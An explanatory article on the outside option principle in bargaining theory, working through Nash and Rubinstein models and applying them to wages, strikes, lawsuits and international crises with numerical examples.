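# The outside option principle and what weaker parties can claim in bargaining

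## Outside options and two ways of counting them

The outside option principle is a result in bargaining theory, the branch of economics about how people divide a gain they can only make together. Under the principle, what a bargainer could get by walking away changes the deal only if it is more than they would have got by staying. Economists worked this out in the 1980s, and it conflicts with the common belief that a better alternative always gets you a better deal.

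Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together. That 100 is the *pie*, the total value they divide if they agree. The firm gets nothing without this worker. The worker could end the talks and earn 30 elsewhere. This 30 is her *outside option*, which is what a party gets if it chooses to end the negotiation and do something else.

One way to predict her pay is *split-the-difference*, which gives her the 30 she could get elsewhere plus half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65. The other is *deal-me-out*, which gives her the larger of her outside option and her share of the *baseline split*, the division the two would reach if neither could walk away. For two equally patient parties, the baseline split is 50 each. Since 50 is more than 30, she gets 50, the same as she would get if she had no other job available.

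Now suppose the other job pays 60. Split-the-difference gives her 80 and deal-me-out gives her 60. Her outside option is now *binding*, meaning that it is worth more than she would get from bargaining without it.

| Worker's outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Under split-the-difference, each extra unit of outside option raises the worker's pay by half a unit. Under deal-me-out, the first 50 units have no effect on her pay, and each one after that raises it by a full unit. The two predictions differ most when her alternative is about as good as her baseline share, which is awkward because many real alternatives are roughly that good.

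### Nash's formula and where the 30 goes

Both predictions come from the same formula. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, who know each other's tastes. He set some conditions on the deal they would reach. They never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If they would choose a certain deal from a wide range, they would still choose it from a narrower range that includes it. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Nash proved that the deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

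Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures for how much each of them wants each item, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Jack also gave his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack only 3, and the product would drop to 42.

A gain has to be a gain over something. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs from which the formula measures each side's gain; for Bill and Jack it is simply keeping what they already own. With a pie of 100, a share of x for the worker, and disagreement payoffs of d₁ for her and d₂ for the firm, Nash's rule is to maximise

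(x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂),

which gives her x = d₁ + ½(100 − d₁ − d₂).

If the disagreement point is 30 for the worker and 0 for the firm, splitting the difference gives the worker 65 of the 100 available. Each side gains 35, and the product of their gains is 1,225, compared with 20 × 50, or 1,000, at an even split.

Deal-me-out leaves the disagreement point at zero for both and treats the 30 as a floor. The worker will not sign anything worth less than 30 to her. But 50–50 is still available and still has the largest product, 2,500. The floor rules out the even split only when it rises above 50. With a floor of 60, the best remaining deal gives her 60 and the firm 40.

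The disagreement is about where the value of the worker's outside option enters the calculation, and Nash's conditions don't settle it. He placed the zero point at "no cooperation" between the bargainers, which could mean that the worker has left for the other job or that she and the firm are still bargaining. Which meaning applies depends on how the bargaining proceeds.

### Offers, delay and empty threats

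The standard model of that process is *alternating offers*, in which the parties take turns making proposals and responding to them. The worker asks for 70, the firm refuses and proposes 40, the worker refuses and proposes something else, and so on with no fixed end. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) shows what rational players would agree on under this procedure.

In the basic version of the model, impatience gives the two sides a reason to stop bargaining. It is represented by a *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a worker who expects 50 next round will accept 45 now. When both sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, the split is close to even.

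A *credible threat* is one that its maker would want to carry out if it were ignored. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with a house sale. Aruna would sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. They are equally impatient, so they would settle at £60,000. Suppose another buyer has made Aruna a fixed offer of £59,000. Split-the-difference would raise Mohan's price to £64,500, halfway between £59,000 and £70,000. But if Aruna threatens to sell to the other buyer unless Mohan goes above £60,000, Mohan can refuse, because carrying out the threat would cost her £1,000. The offer therefore doesn't change the price. If the other buyer had offered £63,000, the threat would be credible, and Mohan would have to pay £63,000, or at most a penny more.

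Game theorists apply this test by looking for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others from every point in the game onward, so that no one relies on an empty threat. The worker with 30 elsewhere might plan to quit unless she gets 65, while the firm plans to offer 65. Each plan is a best reply to the other. But if the firm offered 50 anyway, she would have to choose between 50 and 30, and she would not quit. Her threat is empty, so the two plans are not a subgame-perfect equilibrium and she cannot use the threat to secure 65.

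The argument assumes that she can choose whether to leave. Two other payoffs are easy to confuse with an outside option. An *inside option* is what a party receives while the negotiation continues without agreement, such as the pleasure Aruna gets from living in her house while she and Mohan haggle. A *breakdown payoff* is what a party gets if an event that neither side chose ends the negotiation. In Muthoo's example, two firms are haggling over the returns from a new technology when a third firm comes out with a better one.

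Split-the-difference is sometimes right, mainly when chance can end the talks. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, compares the two models. If talks may break down by chance after any refusal, a higher breakdown payoff always raises a player's share, even when the payoff is well below that share. Nobody has to threaten anything, because the player may end up with that payoff whether she wants it or not. The correct prediction is 65 if the worker's 30 is what she gets when chance ends the talks, and if that risk is small and is the only thing pushing the two to settle.

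### Where the principle came from

Nash had already seen that his first theory left out threats. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) added a stage before the bargaining in which each side commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. Those commitments fix the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that this only makes sense if the parties can bind themselves in advance, and they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people often can.

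For a long time few economists studied bargaining. Binmore (1991), reviewing the textbook *Bargaining and Markets*, recalls audiences in the late 1970s telling him that "bargaining is not part of economics". In his account, the subject grew quickly after Rubinstein's model, which gave a definite answer and could be extended to include other features, such as an outside option.

Extensions soon followed. In *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Shaked and Sutton (1984) let a firm switch between rival workers, with some friction, to study how employed workers bargain when others are unemployed. Binmore (1985) published models of one seller facing two buyers. In one model, the seller bargains with a buyer by telephone and can hang up and call the other. Sutton's survey *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (1986) used the outside option as its detailed example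 of what the new approach could add to Nash's.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives the fullest treatment of where to put the disagreement point. It compares a model in which the parties settle because they are impatient with one in which they settle because negotiations might break down. As the impatience or the risk becomes very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) later tested the outside option principle in the laboratory, and Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, counts their results as consistent with it.

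All this work was aimed at economists' habit of setting wages in larger models by Nash's formula, with the worker's and the firm's outside options as the disagreement point. Binmore calls this "once standard practice" and seldom appropriate. It can change a model's conclusions a good deal. Suppose an unemployed person lives on 30 and the government raises that to 40. In a model that follows the old practice, every worker's pay rises from 65 to 70. Under the outside option principle, pay stays at 50 if the worker's only alternative is to quit into unemployment. Talamàs notes that the effects of unemployment insurance in labour-market models depend on which approach is used.

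### What it means for a weaker party

Suppose the worker and the firm can make 100 together, the worker has nothing to fall back on, and the firm could make 40 without her. Split-the-difference gives her 30. Deal-me-out gives her 50 even though she has no alternative, because the firm also gets 50 by keeping her, which is more than the 40 it would make alone, so its threat to send her away is not credible.

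In a more extreme case from Muthoo, Jake steals a million dollars and a corruptible policeman catches him. If the policeman reports him, Jake loses the money and may go to prison. Muthoo concludes that the policeman gets only half the money, however severe the penalty, because he would lose the bribe and get nothing in return if he reported Jake. If there were a $600,000 reward for turning thieves in, the bribe would have to be at least that much.

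A weaker party has to look at the other side's outside option as carefully as at its own. In an example from Talamàs, a graduate and an employer split equally what they can produce together, unless one of them has a better alternative. If they can produce 100 and the employer can hire an equally good graduate for 45, the first graduate gets 45 instead of 50, even though her own position hasn't changed.

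Improving a weak alternative may not raise the wage. A worker who spends a year raising her outside option from 10 to 45 would expect her wage to rise by 17.5 under split-the-difference. Under deal-me-out, it stays at 50. The improvement might still be worth having as insurance in case the job disappears.

None of this guarantees a weak party half the gains. The baseline split depends on patience, and Muthoo thinks poor people and poor countries are usually in more of a hurry to settle. If Mohan desperately needs a house and Aruna can wait, he pays something like £69,000 and keeps £1,000 of a £20,000 gain. A low baseline also makes an outside option more likely to help. An outside option of 30 helps a worker whose impatience would otherwise leave her with 20, but not one who could hold out for 50.

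### Questions to ask of a case

To work out what a party can claim in a particular negotiation, it helps to take the questions in this order:

1. How large is the pie, and how would the parties divide it if neither could walk away?
2. Does either side have an outside option worth more than its share of that division? If both do, there is probably no deal to make.
3. When would each side actually receive the payoff it is pointing to: while the talks drag on, after an accident ends them, or only if it decides to leave?
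4. Do the rules give the other side a last chance to improve its offer before someone walks out? Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that apparently minor changes in the order of moves can upset the result.
5. Do real people, in experiments and in labour markets, bargain the way the theory predicts?
6. If all a party can do is fight, leave or withhold its work, what is that worth to it after the costs, and would it really go through with it?
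7. Can the party make its claim larger, and will the other side still have a reason to honour the deal later on?

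## Calculating the split and testing whether an outside option binds

Two equally patient parties who cannot walk away split the pie almost evenly. The exact shares depend on who makes the first offer and on how much a round of delay reduces the pie's value. These shares are the baseline for testing an outside option, which changes the split only if it is worth more to a party than that party's share.

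### The split when nobody can leave

The firm and the worker bargain over a pie of 1 and have the same discount factor d. The firm proposes first. If the worker refuses, she makes the next proposal one round later, when every payoff is worth only d times as much.

A game with a fixed number of rounds is a useful starting point. With one round, the firm can keep everything because the worker gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, the worker makes the last offer and can keep everything, but getting it a round late is worth only d to her now. The firm therefore has to offer her d and keeps 1 − d. With three rounds, the worker can expect 1 − d in the second, so the firm offers her d(1 − d) in the first and keeps 1 − d + d². According to a survey by Binmore and colleagues, Stahl was the first to study alternating offers and worked backwards from a last round in this way.

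With d = 0.9 and a pie of 100, the firm's share in games of one to six rounds is 100, 10, 91, 18.1, 83.7 and 24.7. The share swings widely because it depends heavily on who makes the last offer. The swings shrink as more rounds are added, and the firm's share settles at 52.6.

Rubinstein's game has no last round to work backwards from. But whoever is proposing always faces the same situation, with the whole game still ahead. Suppose the proposer always gets u. A responder who refuses will be the proposer next round and get u then, which is worth du now. The proposer has to offer du and keeps the rest:

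u = 1 − du, so u = 1/(1 + d).

The first proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the other side gets d/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the firm gets 52.6 and the worker gets 47.4. The worker is indifferent between taking 47.4 now and refusing and getting 52.6 a round later.

The firm's advantage from going first shrinks as offers come faster. Suppose the monthly discount factor is 0.9. If the two sides make offers daily instead of monthly, the discount factor per round rises to about 0.9965, and the firm gets 50.1 out of 100.

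### Why there is only one answer

That calculation assumed that the proposer gets the same amount in every round, but players could have more complicated plans. For example, the worker might plan to answer a low offer by demanding far more for the next ten rounds. Rubinstein proved that no such plan can support a different split. His proof is difficult because it covers many kinds of bargaining cost (Rasmusen 2001). Shaked and Sutton found a much shorter one.

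Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. Two facts follow:

- A worker who refuses gets at least m next round, which is worth dm now. She will never settle for less than that, so the firm cannot get more than the remainder: M ≤ 1 − dm.
- A worker who refuses gets at most M next round, which is worth dM now. She will accept anything better than that, so the firm can count on getting the remainder, or as close to it as it likes: m ≥ 1 − dM.

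Together these imply that M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, this is possible only if the gap between M and m is zero. So M and m both equal 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, a proposer can get at most 100, so a proposer gets at least 10. That lower limit implies an upper limit of 91, which implies a lower limit of 18.1, which implies an upper limit of 83.7. These limits are the same figures as in the short games, and they converge on 52.6 from both sides.

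The proof also rules out delay. The firm gets 1/(1 + d) and the worker gets at least d/(1 + d). These shares add up to the whole pie, so the two sides lose none of it by waiting.

Two exceptions to the formula matter in practice. It can fail when the pie isn't finely divisible or when a third party must also agree. In one example from Binmore and colleagues, the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and the discount factor is above 0.99. Waiting a round then costs less than a cent, so either side can credibly hold out for one cent more, and any division can be an equilibrium. In the other example, three people must all agree. If their discount factor is at least one half, any division among them can again be an equilibrium. *Bargaining and Markets* has detailed proofs.

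### Adding the outside options

Now suppose each side can leave after refusing an offer. The firm's outside option is worth e₁ and the worker's is worth e₂. Let u be what the firm gets when it proposes, and v what the worker gets when she proposes.

A worker who refuses the firm's offer can take e₂ at once or stay and get v next round, which is worth dv now. She will choose whichever is larger, so the firm has to offer her that much. The firm is in the same position when she proposes:

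u = 1 − max(e₂, dv)

v = 1 − max(e₁, du)

To solve these, guess which options bind and check the guess. Suppose only the worker's does. Then u = 1 − e₂. When she proposes, she has to give the firm d(1 − e₂), so v = 1 − d(1 − e₂). The guess is right if she prefers leaving to waiting, that is, if e₂ is more than dv. Substituting for v, the condition is

e₂ > d − d² + d²e₂, or e₂ > d/(1 + d).

The right-hand side is her baseline share as responder, so her option binds exactly when it is worth more than that share. The table gives the full solution when the firm proposes first and the two options add up to no more than the pie.

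| Which options bind | When | Firm gets | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | e₁ and e₂ are both at most d/(1 + d) | 1/(1 + d) | d/(1 + d) |
| Only the worker's | e₂ > d/(1 + d) and e₁ ≤ d(1 − e₂) | 1 − e₂ | e₂ |
| Only the firm's | e₁ > d/(1 + d) and e₂ ≤ d(1 − e₁) | 1 − d(1 − e₁) | d(1 − e₁) |
| Both | e₁ > d(1 − e₂) and e₂ > d(1 − e₁) | 1 − e₂ | e₂ |

The first three rows show the theorem of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that the theorem applies when e₁ + e₂ is less than 2d/(1 + d). There is then only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither side leaves.

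Shaked and Sutton's method of proof still works. The range of possible payoffs for the firm as proposer is at most d times the range for the worker as proposer, and vice versa. Each range is therefore at most d² times itself, so it must be zero. A fixed outside option can't widen either range, because it only sets a minimum on what the responder will accept.

With d = 0.9, the theorem covers options that add up to less than 94.7 out of 100. Between 94.7 and 100, both options can bind at once. Suppose the firm could get 50 elsewhere and the worker 48. If the firm proposes first, it offers her 48 and keeps 52. If she proposes first, she offers the firm 50 and keeps 50. The 2 left over goes to whoever proposes. This range shrinks to nothing as rounds become very short.

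If the outside options add up to more than the pie, there is no deal. Suppose the pie is 100, and the firm could get 60 elsewhere and the worker 50. The firm would have to give her 50 to keep her, which would leave it with 50, less than it could get elsewhere. The equations no longer apply, because they assume that the proposer wants an agreement. The two lose nothing overall by separating, since they make 110 apart and only 100 together.

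A deal is possible only if the two sides' outside options add up to no more than the amount being divided. If a worker and a firm are dividing 100, the worker's option of 30 is too small to bind in an ordinary negotiation. But if the firm could get 80 elsewhere, at most 20 would remain for her, and she would leave.

### What an option of 30 does

In the earlier example, the firm has no outside option, the pie is 100 and d = 0.9, so the worker's baseline share is 47.4. She could earn 30 elsewhere, which is less than her baseline share, so the firm still offers her 47.4.

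A threat to leave would be as empty here as it was with an even split, because leaving for 30 would cost her 17.4.

Saving the threat to leave for later doesn't help her, as Cunyat (1998) explains in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*. Her next chance to leave comes two rounds later, when the 30 will be worth only 24.3 in today's terms. If she were ever going to leave, she would do better to leave now. So she only has to compare the value of leaving today with what she would get by bargaining to the end without leaving.

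### What an option of 60 does

Now raise the other job to 60. The firm offers her 60 and keeps 40.

If she refused and stayed, the firm would accept 36 on her turn, because 40 a round later would be worth that much to it. She would get the other 64, but a round late, so it would be worth 57.6 to her now. Leaving gives her 60, so this time she would go, and the option binds.

Osborne sets out the complete strategies for this case. With these numbers, the firm always offers the worker 60 and accepts any proposal that leaves it at least 36. The worker always asks for 64, accepts any offer of at least 60, and leaves if the firm offers less. They agree on 60 in the first round, so she never takes the other job.

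It may seem odd that she gets no more than 60 when she brings the firm 100 and it has nobody else. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, raises the question using the example of an academic economist who is negotiating with one university and has a fixed offer from another. The economist must get at least the value of that offer, but it isn't obvious whether she gets more.

In this model she gets exactly that value if the university makes the first offer. The firm in the example can always make an offer before the worker leaves, and it needs to offer only enough to keep her. If she demands 65 and the firm offers 60, the most she can get is 60, either by accepting or by leaving, because waiting for her own turn would get her only 57.6. As Cunyat puts it, the option just raises the least she will accept. The result depends on when people can leave. A proposer who could leave as soon as the other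 side refused would be in a much stronger position.

At exactly 60 she is indifferent between staying and leaving, but in equilibrium she stays. Osborne explains why using a one-round version of the game. If she rejected 60 but accepted anything above it, the firm would want to offer the smallest amount above 60. No such amount exists, so the firm would have no best offer, and her rejecting 60 can't be part of an equilibrium.

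If she makes the first offer, she asks for 64 and gets it, because the firm would lose by waiting. Her advantage of 4 from going first falls to 0.4 if the discount factor is 0.99.

### Options that are not fixed

So far we have assumed that the other job pays the same whenever the worker takes it. Often her alternatives will improve because she will finish a qualification or a rival firm will open. Cunyat describes a model by Rubio in which the responder's outside option changes over time. The option affects the deal if it will exceed the baseline share of d/(1 + d) in at least one round when she could take it.

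A future option can therefore raise her pay today, though by less the further away it is. If she has no alternative now but will have a job worth 60 in two rounds, then with d = 0.9 the firm has to offer her 57.6 now. If the job is ten rounds away, the firm has to offer 51.8, and if it is twenty rounds away, 48.9. Her gain over her baseline shrinks by a tenth with each extra round of waiting. A future job worth 30 adds nothing, however soon it arrives.

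The value of an outside option may also depend on another negotiation. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. One values the good at 100 and the other at less than 100. If the players are very patient and don't change their behaviour in response to earlier refusals, the price is 50 or the second buyer's value, whichever is larger, as deal-me-out predicts.

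But if behaviour can depend on what happened earlier, and the seller chooses whom to approach, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. Even when the second buyer values the good at 60, the price can stay at 50 if everyone expects the seller to go back to whichever buyer has just refused. Neither buyer then worries about losing the good to the other. The first buyer may instead agree to pay nearly 100 because a refusal would send the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the second buyer.

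Abreu and Manea restore the usual prediction by ruling out extreme versions of both patterns. Their restrictions seem reasonable for many markets, but a party relying on a rival bidder should check whether they hold. A firm offer at a fixed price is a safer input to the equations than an offer the party only hopes to negotiate.

### When one side is more patient

Few weak parties are as patient as the people they bargain with. Let the firm's discount factor be d₁ and the worker's d₂. With no outside options, the equations become u = 1 − d₂v and v = 1 − d₁u. If the firm proposes first, the shares are:

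- firm: (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)
- worker: d₂(1 − d₁)/(1 − d₁d₂)

The worker's share is also the new threshold for her outside option, which matters only if it is worth more than this.

There is a simpler formula for short rounds. A discount rate is the speed at which a payoff loses value while its owner waits. Call the firm's rate r₁ and the worker's r₂. If a round lasts a short time t, then 1 − d₁ is about r₁t, 1 − d₂ is about r₂t, and 1 − d₁d₂ is about (r₁ + r₂)t. The t cancels out, and the shares tend to

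r₂/(r₁ + r₂) for the firm and r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for the worker.

Each side's share is approximately the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the firm's rate is 1% a month and the worker's is 9%, she gets about 10 out of 100 and the firm gets about 90. The approximation is already good with monthly offers. Using discount factors of 0.99 for the firm and 0.91 for the worker, she gets 9.2 if the firm proposes first and 10.1 if she does.

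At an even split, a month's delay would cost the worker 9% of 50, or 4.5, and the firm only 0.5, so the firm could easily hold out for more. At 10 and 90, a month's delay costs each of them 0.9, so the firm no longer has an advantage in waiting. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so rates of 0.1% and 0.9% would produce the same split.

If the worker has an outside option worth 8, nothing changes, because she already gets 10. If it is worth 15, she gets 15. The next table shows her payoff for several outside options and degrees of impatience, with short rounds and the firm's discount rate fixed at 1%.

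| Worker's discount rate | No option | Option of 8 | Option of 15 | Option of 30 | Option of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 60 |
| 4% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 9% | 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 19% | 5 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

A patient opponent lowers the baseline, so modest options can bind. An option of 15 is useless to a worker who is as patient as the firm, but it raises the pay of the worker with a 9% rate by half. A worker can tell whether the option will help without knowing the rates precisely, because an option of 15 binds whenever she is more than about six times as impatient as the firm.

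She still gets no premium over her outside option. The model predicts 15, because the firm knows she would accept 15 rather than leave. Using the 15 as the disagreement point and adding a tenth of the remaining 85 would instead give her 23.5.

Patience also affects how much the firm's own alternatives matter. A firm that already gets 90 has no reason to leave for less, so the worker could ignore a threat to leave for 80. An alternative worth 95, however, would cut her share to 5. If she also had an option worth 8, they could not reach a deal, because their alternatives would add up to more than the 100 they have to split.

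All these figures assume that delay costs each side a percentage of what it will get. Sometimes the main cost is instead a fixed sum per round, such as a lawyer's fee. Rubinstein analysed this case too, and Binmore and colleagues report that the side with the lower cost takes everything, or nearly everything, even if the difference in costs is small. If a round costs the firm 1 and the worker 2, the firm gets all 100 when it proposes first, and the worker keeps just 1 when she proposes first. With a baseline that low, almost any outside option binds. If she could get 8 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay her 8.

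## Separating delay, accidental breakdown and walking out

So far the worker's alternative has been another job, which she can take only by quitting. But she might also receive money while the talks continue, or receive something if an outside event ends them. With a pie of 100 and equally patient parties, a payoff of 20 can raise her share by 10, by 5 or not at all, depending on how she would receive it.

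### Where to put the disagreement point

In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish walking out and accidental breakdown from a third way of failing to agree, an impasse, in which talks go on forever without a deal.

Their rule sets the disagreement point at what each side would get from an impasse, allowing for the chance that an outside event ends it. Outside options don't affect this point and only set a minimum on what each side gets from the bargain. The rule covers both the impatience model and the breakdown model in the 1986 paper by Binmore and colleagues.

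Let λ be the rate at which outside events end the talks, so that a λ of 5% a year means roughly a one-in-twenty chance each year. Let b be a side's breakdown payoff, ρ its discount rate and q the value of an impasse to it. Over a year of impasse, waiting costs this side ρq, while the chance of moving from q to b is worth λ(b − q). At the correct value of q, these cancel out:

ρq = λ(b − q), so q = λb/(λ + ρ).

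If the side also receives an income of g a year while the talks last, q becomes (g + λb)/(λ + ρ).

Each side also has a bargaining weight of 1/(λ + ρ). The parties maximise the product of their gains over q, as in Nash's formula, but with each gain raised to the power of that side's weight. For a pie of fixed size, this gives a simple condition on the shares x₁ and x₂:

(λ + ρ₁)(x₁ − q₁) = (λ + ρ₂)(x₂ − q₂).

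Each side of the equation is what one party loses per year of delay, counting the wait, the risk of breakdown and any income it receives meanwhile. The parties settle where these losses are equal. If their discount rates are equal, each gets its q plus half of what remains.

The last step is to compare these shares with the outside options, as before.

### Three ways to have 20

Suppose the weaker side has 20, the other side has nothing, and both have a discount rate of 5% a year.

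| How the weaker side would get the 20 | Its disagreement payoff | Its share | Other side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By walking out | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| After an accidental breakdown (λ = 5%) | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| As income during delay | 20 | 60 | 40 |

An outside option of 20 is too small to bind, so the split stays even.

As a breakdown payoff, the 20 counts for half its value, because q = 0.05 × 20/0.10 = 10. It counts for more when breakdown is more likely, so the share rises from 51.7 if λ is 1% to 58 if λ is 20%, and approaches 60 as the risk of breakdown becomes much more important than impatience.

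If the 20 is income during delay, it is the total value of a stream of payments. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, values a stream that lasts forever at the yearly income divided by the discount rate. At 5%, an inside option worth 20 is an income of 1 a year. With a 60–40 split, the weaker side loses 3 by waiting a year but receives 1, for a net loss of 2, and the other side also loses 2.

One alternative can belong to two classes. For example, a worker might end up in the same job whether she quits or the firm collapses. If that job is worth 20, she gets 55, because it counts as a breakdown payoff and the floor set by her option to quit is too low to affect the outcome. If it is worth 60, her disagreement payoff is 30 and she gets 65, compared with 60 if quitting were the only way into that job.

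Inside options can also determine whether an outside option binds. Muthoo discusses a married couple who could divorce, or stay together but stop cooperating. Suppose cooperation is worth 100, and an uncooperative marriage would give the wife 20 and the husband nothing. Bargaining then gives her 60 and him 40. If divorce would give him 45, his threat to leave is credible, so he gets 45 and she gets 55. If her inside option were also zero, he would get 50 from bargaining anyway, and his threat to leave would not be credible. Once divorce binds, a further increase in her inside option does not raise her share.

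### A strike

During a strike, the disagreement point depends on what each side receives while the strike lasts. Binmore and colleagues note that the rule applies directly to flows of money such as wages. If the workers and the firm together make 100 a week, but during a strike the workers get 20 a week in strike pay and the firm earns nothing, the wage bill will be 60 a week. If the firm can earn 40 a week during the strike by selling from stock, the wage bill will be 40 a week. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before facing the miners' union.

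But strike funds run out, and both sides know this in advance. *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991) models a union that can pay its strikers only for a limited time. In the example above, with no sales from stock, the workers would get 60 if the fund never ran out. By Barth's formula, at a discount rate of 5% a year, they get 53.9 if it lasts ten years and 50.5 if it lasts one. This assumes that their other jobs pay less than 50.

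If other jobs pay 55, workers without a deal would stay on strike while the fund lasted and then leave for those jobs. With a one-year fund, the deal gives them 55.2, and this rises towards 60 for longer funds. The outside option affects their pay even though it is worth less than the deal, because they would take it when the strike pay stopped. Barth therefore puts the workers' disagreement point at a weighted average of strike pay and the outside option.

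The payoffs can change during a strike for other reasons. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* analyzes a dispute in which the payoffs change at a known date, perhaps because the firm hires replacement workers or because strikers become eligible for unemployment insurance. A bankruptcy caused by the strike would be an accidental breakdown. Suppose the fund is unlimited, but each year the firm has a 5% risk of a bankruptcy that would end the strike pay and leave both sides with nothing. The strike pay then counts for 10 instead of 20, and the workers get 55.

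Whether the workers would actually strike also matters. If they kept working under an old contract that paid them 45, the firm would still earn 55 and nobody would lose by waiting. The workers would have no leverage unless they could credibly threaten to stop work. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, the union decides in each period whether to strike. The model has equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before settling, although both sides are rational and fully informed. Strike pay belongs in the disagreement point only if refusing an offer would lead to a strike.

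### A lawsuit

A legal threat can be an inside or an outside option. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, distinguishes the two by whether the party can carry out its threat and still have something left to bargain over. If so, the threat is an inside option, but if carrying it out ends the bargaining, it is an outside option.

In *Edwards v. Allouez Mining Co.*, an 1878 American case, a mill was depositing sand on land downstream. The landowner had apparently bought the land hoping to make the company buy it at a much higher price, and wanted an injunction, a court order to stop the mill. Wickelgren supposes that running the mill is worth 100 to the company and costs the landowner 20.

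If the mill could reopen later, the landowner could keep it shut while they bargained. The landowner would have clean land worth 20 and the company would earn nothing, so the company would pay 60 to reopen, as in the table above. But if a shutdown would drive the mill's customers away permanently, the company would have no reason to pay afterwards. The injunction would then be an outside option, and the landowner would get only 20.

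In that case the landowner gets 20 rather than 50. The mill keeps running while the two sides talk, so the company already has its 100 and is in no hurry. The landowner's baseline share is therefore zero, and the outside option of 20 binds even though it is less than half of 100.

Often nobody is sure whether the damage would be permanent. If the landowner thinks the mill has a 40% chance of surviving a shutdown, the injunction is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36. The company has to pay that much even if it knows the mill would fail, unless it can prove this to the landowner.

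Wickelgren's other cases show that the settlement depends heavily on whether a duty ever ends. In a simplified version of *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal*, a mining company has promised to put back a farmer's topsoil. The work would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer. The farmer can get only $8,000 by threatening to insist on the work, because once the soil is back there is nothing left to negotiate. If they split the difference, the company would instead pay $19,000 to get out of the job. Doing the work in stages doesn't raise what the farmer can get, because each load of soil leaves less to do.

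A duty to deliver coal every month is different, because after each delivery the parties are back where they started. Suppose the deliveries cost the supplier 10 a month more than the contract price and benefit the customer by 2 a month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the supplier's losses have a present value of 100 and the customer's benefits 20. The supplier would pay 60 to be released. If it could instead break the contract and pay damages of 80, that would be an outside option, but it would not affect the price of release because 80 is more than 60.

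Some threats have to be divided into parts. In *Pile v. Pedrick*, a factory wall extended just over an inch onto a neighbour's land. Suppose that rebuilding the wall would cost its owner $10,000, and that the strip is worth $1,000 to him and $400 to the neighbour. The $10,000 gives the neighbour no leverage, because nobody can recover it once the wall is down. But the neighbour could still sell the right to use the strip afterwards, for $700. Having the wall removed is therefore an outside option worth $700, so the owner has to pay that amount. If they split the difference over everything at stake, including the rebuilding cost, he would pay $5,700.

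### A crisis that may slide into war

Suppose two equally patient states are bargaining over territory worth 100. A war would destroy much of its value, leaving the stronger state with 40 and the weaker with nothing. Neither would choose to fight, since each can expect 50 from bargaining. If war could start only by choice, both states could ignore it and would split the territory evenly. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models the use of force as such a choice, an outside option that each side may take instead of accepting an offer or making another.

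But a crisis can also turn into a war that neither government wanted, because of a false alarm or a collision at sea. Each state's payoff from such a war is then a breakdown payoff. If the yearly risk of war is 5% and the discount rate is also 5%, the disagreement point is 0 for the weaker state and 20 for the stronger, and the weaker state's share falls from 50 to 40.

Now suppose the weaker state arms itself, so that a war would leave it with 10 and the stronger state with 20. It still wouldn't choose to fight for 10, but its share of the territory rises to 47.5. The table shows the weaker state's share for different outcomes of a war and different risks.

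| War would leave the weaker / stronger state with | War only by choice | Accident risk of 5% a year | Accident risk of 1% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 40 | 50 | 40 | 31.8 |
| 10 / 20 | 50 | 47.5 | 45.4 |
| 0 / 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The arms help because they change what each side can expect if the talks continue. The weaker state has less to fear from refusing an offer, and the stronger state has more. Neither has to make a credible threat, because war can start without anyone deciding to start it. Of the gain of 7.5, only 2.5 comes from the weaker state's better result in a war, and the other 5 comes from the stronger state's worse result. A state that would lose everything in a war can therefore still gain from being able to inflict heavy losses on the winner, as the last row shows.

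Arms matter more as the risk of war grows relative to impatience. When that risk is 1% a week, arms add almost 14 to the weaker state's share, because over a few weeks the risk of war matters far more than the loss from waiting.

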